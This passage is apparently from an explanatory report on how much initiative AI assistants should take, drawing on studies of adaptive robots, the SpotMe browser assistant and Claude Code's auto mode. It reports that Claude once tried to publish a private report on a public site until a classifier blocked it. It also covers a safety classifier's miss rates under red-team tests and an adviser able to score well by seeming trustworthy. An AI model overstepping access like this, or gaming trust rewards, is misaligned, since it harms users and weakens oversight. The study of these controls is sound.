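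Where possible, the employer should track what happens after people use the assistant. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes a field experiment that tracked how many candidates interviewed by a voice agent received offers, started work and stayed in the job. For Martin's assistant, the equivalent would be to track whether meetings took place at times that suited everyone and how many had to be rescheduled.

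### Running the test for weeks

A single session can't show how people's responses to an assistant's initiative change over time. They may enjoy it on the first day and find it tiresome by the tenth. They may also check everything at first and later stop checking. *Voice Agents* makes the same point about preference ratings, even those from real users, and suggests testing whether an assistant still follows a correction in later sessions.

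*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) describes a study in which blind participants used a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. This let the researchers follow how participants balanced their independence against the robot's help as they gained experience. Very few studies of assistive robots have lasted this long, and most tests of navigation aids take only a few hours.

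An office test could run for at least a month, with each person using one version throughout. Switching people between versions every week would require fewer participants, but habits from one week could affect the next. For example, someone who spends a week with an assistant that acts alone may get used to checking the calendar and keep doing so after the assistant starts asking first.

At the end of the test, everyone could try the other versions for a few days and choose one to keep. This choice is better evidence of preference than a rating because people have to live with it, and by then they would know what each version was like on a busy day. The employer should look at how many people chose each version, not only at which was most popular. Even in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where checks along the way were clearly popular, seven of the 48 people preferred to check only at the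 end.

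## Changing the level of initiative in use

User testing can give a sensible starting level, but people's needs change after release. Martin may want more help in the week before the budget is due, and less when he has time to manage his own calendar. He can change the level himself, for example by telling the assistant to ask before it accepts any invitation. The assistant can also adjust the level using information about him and the situation.

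If Martin sets the level of initiative, he knows what to expect, but he has to find the setting and remember to change it. An assistant that adjusts the level itself saves him that work, but it may misjudge what he wants, and he may not understand why it has started behaving differently.

### A robot that adapted to the situation

Kraus, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Including Social Expectations for Trustworthy Proactive Human-Robot Dialogue*, compared an adaptive household robot with four versions that each kept to one level: waiting, notifying, suggesting or intervening. The 163 participants watched online videos filmed from the user's point of view. The video paused whenever the robot needed an answer, and the next clip depended on what the participant chose.

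Each person saw six scenes with one version of the robot. In four of them, the adaptive robot varied its level:

- *Groceries on the table*. It suggested putting them away, since people may have their own way of arranging them.
- *A half-read newspaper*. The user had left it to answer the phone, so the robot did nothing unless asked.
- *A drink that had run out*. It told the user that there were alternatives but didn't pick one, because it did not know their taste.
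- *An empty bottle*. It threw the bottle away without asking.

The researchers chose these responses in advance, using published guidelines and their own judgement. The robot learned nothing about the person using it.

The table shows the results after the last scene. The trust score is a person's trust in the robot minus their general willingness to trust such systems, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The last column shows how often people accepted the robot's help or asked for it.

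| Version | Trust score | Help accepted or requested |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.15 | 77% |
| Notifies | 0.12 | 77% |
| Suggests | 0.11 | 62% |
| Intervenes | −0.22 | 65% |
| Adapts | 0.43 | 83% |

The adaptive robot had the highest average on both measures, and Kraus and colleagues conclude that adapting increases trust. The evidence for this is weak. Trust differed significantly across the five versions overall, but no two versions differed significantly. Trust in the adaptive robot rose between the fourth scene and the last, but so did trust in the robot that always intervened. The adaptive robot's lead also depends on subtracting people's general willingness to trust, which happened to be lowest in its group. Without that correction, the robot that always made suggestions scored slightly higher, at 5.37 against 5.26.

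The newspaper scene shows how hard it is to guess what people expect. The researchers assumed nobody would want help, because the user had not finished reading. Yet 54% of the people with the adaptive robot asked it to tidy up. When the robot offered to tidy up, only 23% agreed. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to change their plans when the robot stays in the background.

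### Learning when to change level

A system can also learn when to change level. *Improving Proactive Dialog Agents Using Socially-Aware Reinforcement Learning* describes an adviser for a business game in which players make 12 decisions, such as which manager to hire. The researchers recorded 308 people playing and used the data to build simulated players and a model that estimates how much a player trusts the adviser. The adviser learned by trial and error which of the same four levels to use at each step, earning rewards for high trust, good decisions and speed.

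In 500 simulated games per strategy, an adviser that always intervened produced the best decisions but the lowest trust, 2.46 out of 5. One that always waited had the highest trust, 3.18. The learned strategy came close to the best on both measures, with a trust score of 3.10 and the second-best decisions. Its most common action was notifying players.

No real person has tested this strategy, and the adviser always knew the best option, which Martin's assistant does not. The reward was also larger for high trust than for a good decision, so an adviser that was sometimes wrong could do well by seeming trustworthy. A product that learns its level of initiative should give more weight to whether its actions turn out to be right.

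### Letting the user set a ceiling

*Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) combines the two approaches in SpotMe, a browser extension that helps people explore a public dashboard on fatal police use of force in the United States. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe sends the last 30 seconds of screenshots, speech, and mouse and keyboard activity to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The model weighs the strength of the evidence, the likely benefit of helping, the possible harm of staying silent, and the harm of an unwanted interruption. SpotMe then stays silent, offers help, or helps without asking.

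Suppose a user says that 70% of the incidents involved Black people when the chart shows 35%. The evidence of a misreading is strong and a correction takes only one line, so SpotMe corrects the user without asking. If the user only sounds puzzled, SpotMe may ask first.

Users can limit this behaviour. "Assist" allows all three responses, "Ask" allows SpotMe to ask or stay silent, and "Silence" means it never speaks first. Software outside the model enforces the limit, so the model cannot exceed it even if it misjudges the situation. Users can also switch off types of help, such as interpreting the data, and choose whether SpotMe may see the screen, hear speech or track the mouse and keyboard.

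An "Audit" panel explains why SpotMe acted, listing what it detected, how it interpreted the situation and why it chose that response. The panel also covers some of the times SpotMe stayed silent. The model generates these explanations, and they may not describe the computation that produced its decision.

In sessions of about 90 minutes, 16 people used SpotMe for a few minutes, studied the panel, and then tried the settings. Thirteen agreed that it generally spoke up at appropriate moments. All 16 agreed that seeing its silent decisions helped them understand it. Before seeing them, three had mistaken the silence for a delay or thought SpotMe was waiting for a question.

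Explanations did not always persuade people. Five disagreed with a decision or with part of the reasoning. Five could see what SpotMe had observed but not how it had inferred their state of mind, and one of them asked, "How would it know I'm confused?"

At the end, seven people chose Assist, four chose Ask and two chose Silence. The other three wanted different ceilings for different situations. One wanted direct help with unfamiliar topics but preferred SpotMe to ask first when he felt confident. Even people who chose Assist expected restraint, and one said he would switch to Ask if SpotMe kept "pinging me over and over again".

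Nine people let SpotMe use all its sources of information, but four of them still chose Ask or Silence. So someone who lets an assistant see all their information hasn't necessarily agreed to be interrupted. Martin may be happy for his assistant to read every email so that it can answer his questions well, but still not want it to speak first.

The panel also had a drawback. Once people knew what SpotMe detected, some began to work in ways it could track, such as highlighting text on purpose. Five of the 16 did this or expected to need to, and one found the idea tiring.

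Everyone in the study saw the explanations before choosing a ceiling, so the study can't show whether the explanations changed anyone's choice. People also chose after a single session on a researcher's computer, and they might choose differently for an assistant that watched their own screen every day.

### Emergencies and fact-checking

In *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated ten published user studies of assistants, using language models in place of the human participants, and compared the results with the original ones.

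In one of the original studies, Zargham and colleagues asked 15 people to rank nine situations in which a voice assistant speaks unprompted. The table gives the median human ranks for five of these situations, where 1 is the most useful, appropriate or invasive.

| Situation | Useful | Appropriate | Invasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Health risk | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Meeting reminder | 3 | 3 | 5 |
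| Checking a fact | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Clarifying a disagreement | 8 | 8 | 1 |

The simulated participants wanted the assistant to act at once in an emergency and to wait for a request before checking a fact. The human rankings are consistent with these preferences but don't establish them, because people ranked how welcome an interruption was and didn't choose between a notification, a suggestion and an action. The human participants generally preferred the assistant to ask permission or give some cue before it spoke.

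The simulation also misjudged clarifying a disagreement, which people found the most invasive situation. Simulated participants ranked it sixth for invasiveness and fifth for usefulness. In several studies, they also responded to assistants more readily than people did. A team could use simulated users to find situations worth testing, but should set the levels of initiative from real users' answers.

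The human rankings show that a single setting for the whole assistant is too coarse. Martin would want his assistant to interrupt a meeting if the building were on fire, but he would probably not want it to correct his figures aloud in front of Ruth, even if the correction was right.

### Permission settings for coding agents

Users of coding agents now make these choices in their everyday work. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command it ran on the user's computer. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that this default was safe but meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

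Claude Code users could loosen the setting by allowing certain commands in advance, clicking "don't ask again", or bypassing the checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

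In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode as a middle option between having the user approve every action and having them approve none. A separate classifier reviews each action before it runs. It lets safe actions proceed and aims to block those that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

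On Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, this moves most actions from level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs the human. The levels don't account for a second program that can reject an action.

The classifier also considers whether the user can undo an action. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any. A leak of information outside the company can't be undone. In one internal case, Claude failed to upload a report to a private drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. It will never approve sending secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

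People can choose different levels of initiative for different work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all of his own coding and often runs three or four sessions at once. When Claude Code reviews colleagues' work on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself.

### How experience changes supervision

Anthropic studied how people supervise Claude Code in early 2026, before auto mode. According to the notes site jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%.

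People may interrupt an agent more often as they stop approving each of its actions. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, but once they stop approving each step, they have to step in when the agent goes wrong. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* similarly reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual. More interruptions therefore don't always mean that people trust an agent less.

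The figures don't prove that experience changes people. Those who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, and others may have stopped using it. Some of the change may also come from people learning where the settings are. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a repost of the study's text, acknowledges that users may simply have been adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

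Two SpotMe users described the opposite trend. They wanted direct help while a dashboard or topic was new, and wanted SpotMe to ask first once they knew it better. The trends may differ because people can let an agent do more as they learn how it behaves, but need less help as they learn the task itself. A new employee in Martin's office might want many suggestions about how to run a budget meeting, but not yet trust the assistant to send anything. A year later, the employee might want fewer suggestions but trust the assistant to send things for them.

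### Approving without reading

Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests to perform single actions. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they did exercise judgement when they had a whole approach to consider.

A controlled test gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

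The testers worked in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can work with fewer interruptions. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own code, they would still miss more than half.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work.

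Automatic review missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the controlled test, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Those reviews will work better if they are rare. If Martin approves 40 trivial calendar entries a day, he is likely to stop reading carefully and approve a message that would offend a client.

### Treating one refusal as a lasting preference

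People often decline help they would accept at another time. Xuan and colleagues quote a study of a smart-home assistant in which one participant turned down a suggestion because it wasn't immediately useful, but acknowledged that it could be valuable. An assistant that recorded this as a dislike would stop offering something the person might want the next day.

Suppose Martin welcomes 80% of his assistant's drafts and dismisses the rest. The chance that he dismisses at least one of the first five is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the assistant stopped offering drafts after one dismissal, it would probably stop within days, even though he likes most of them. The assistant should wait for several refusals, on different days and in different circumstances, before it stops.

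It could also ask what he meant, because a single button for closing the message can't distinguish "not now" from "don't offer this again". Khan and colleagues found that people disagree about how much an assistant should infer. One participant wanted to tell SpotMe "Don't stay silent next time" and have it remember. Another objected when an earlier negative comment seemed to have made SpotMe quieter, because he had not asked for that. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping a user's opinion of one decision separate from any change to future behaviour, and making the change explicit if the user wants one.

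The same mistake can raise the level of initiative. Someone who clicks "don't ask again" to get past a harmless command may be giving permission for many others. In Claude Code, auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost any command, but those rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode. A safer design would state exactly what the click allows and let the permission expire.

### Raising the level before the assistant is reliable enough

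People's confidence can grow faster than the evidence for it. Suppose Martin has approved 30 replies in a row without finding a mistake, and the assistant offers to start sending them by itself. If it made mistakes in 10% of replies, the chance of 30 correct ones in a row would be about 4%, so he can be fairly sure that its error rate is below 10%. But to be equally sure that the rate is below 1%, he would need about 300 correct replies in a row.

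These numbers hold only if he notices every mistake. If he caught only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, he would need to approve about 220 replies without finding a mistake to rule out an error rate of 10%. Frequent approval is therefore poor evidence for raising the level unless someone has checked a sample carefully.

The evidence also applies only to the kind of work that produced it. A team that has seen three hundred correct replies about internal meetings still knows little about how the assistant will handle an angry client. A new version of the underlying model may behave differently, so a team should repeat its checks after an update.

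Anthropic raised Claude Code's default level of initiative in stages. Auto mode was first a preview for teams, then an option for everyone, and became the default about five months after its launch. Meanwhile, Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the classifier with artificial attacks. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. Holding back some attacks matters because a developer can fix every known failure without making the system more reliable in general.

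Raising the level too slowly also has drawbacks. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic argues that users give agents less latitude than the agents can handle. It compares how long the agent works without stopping to METR's estimate that models can do tasks that take a person about five hours. Anthropic notes that these measures differ, since an agent may finish such a task in minutes. Users may also have good reasons to supervise a capable agent, for example if a mistake would have serious consequences.

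### Signs that the level is wrong

A team can learn a lot from how people respond to an assistant, but most signs have more than one explanation. The table lists some signs a team could look for.

| What the team sees | What it may mean | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People approve nearly every request | Too low: the assistant asks about safe actions. Or people have stopped reading | Check a sample of approved actions for errors |
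| People write broad permissions or bypass the checks | Too low: approval takes too much effort | See which requests they were trying to avoid |
| People do by hand what the assistant could have offered to do | Too low, or they don't know it can help | Offer help with those tasks to some users |
| People often undo its actions | Too high for that kind of action | Ask whether the action was wrong or merely unauthorised |
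| People check its work after every action | Too high, or it reports too little | Improve the reports and see if the checking stops |
| People interrupt more often | Too high, or they have moved from approving to watching | See whether they reverse its work or just add information |
| People ignore most offers | It starts too often, or at bad moments | Compare offers made at different times |

The team should look at the undo rate for each function separately. If people undo 1% of the assistant's calendar entries and 15% of its replies, an average would hide the problem with replies. People can only undo what they notice, so a low rate is reassuring for calendar entries, which Martin sees every day, but not for emails the assistant has filed in folders he never opens.

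The team also needs to know whether people object to what the assistant starts or to what it decides. Claude Code's users were tired of approving steps in work they had requested, so Anthropic let the agent decide more on its own. The same change would make things worse for someone annoyed by SpotMe's unprompted messages.
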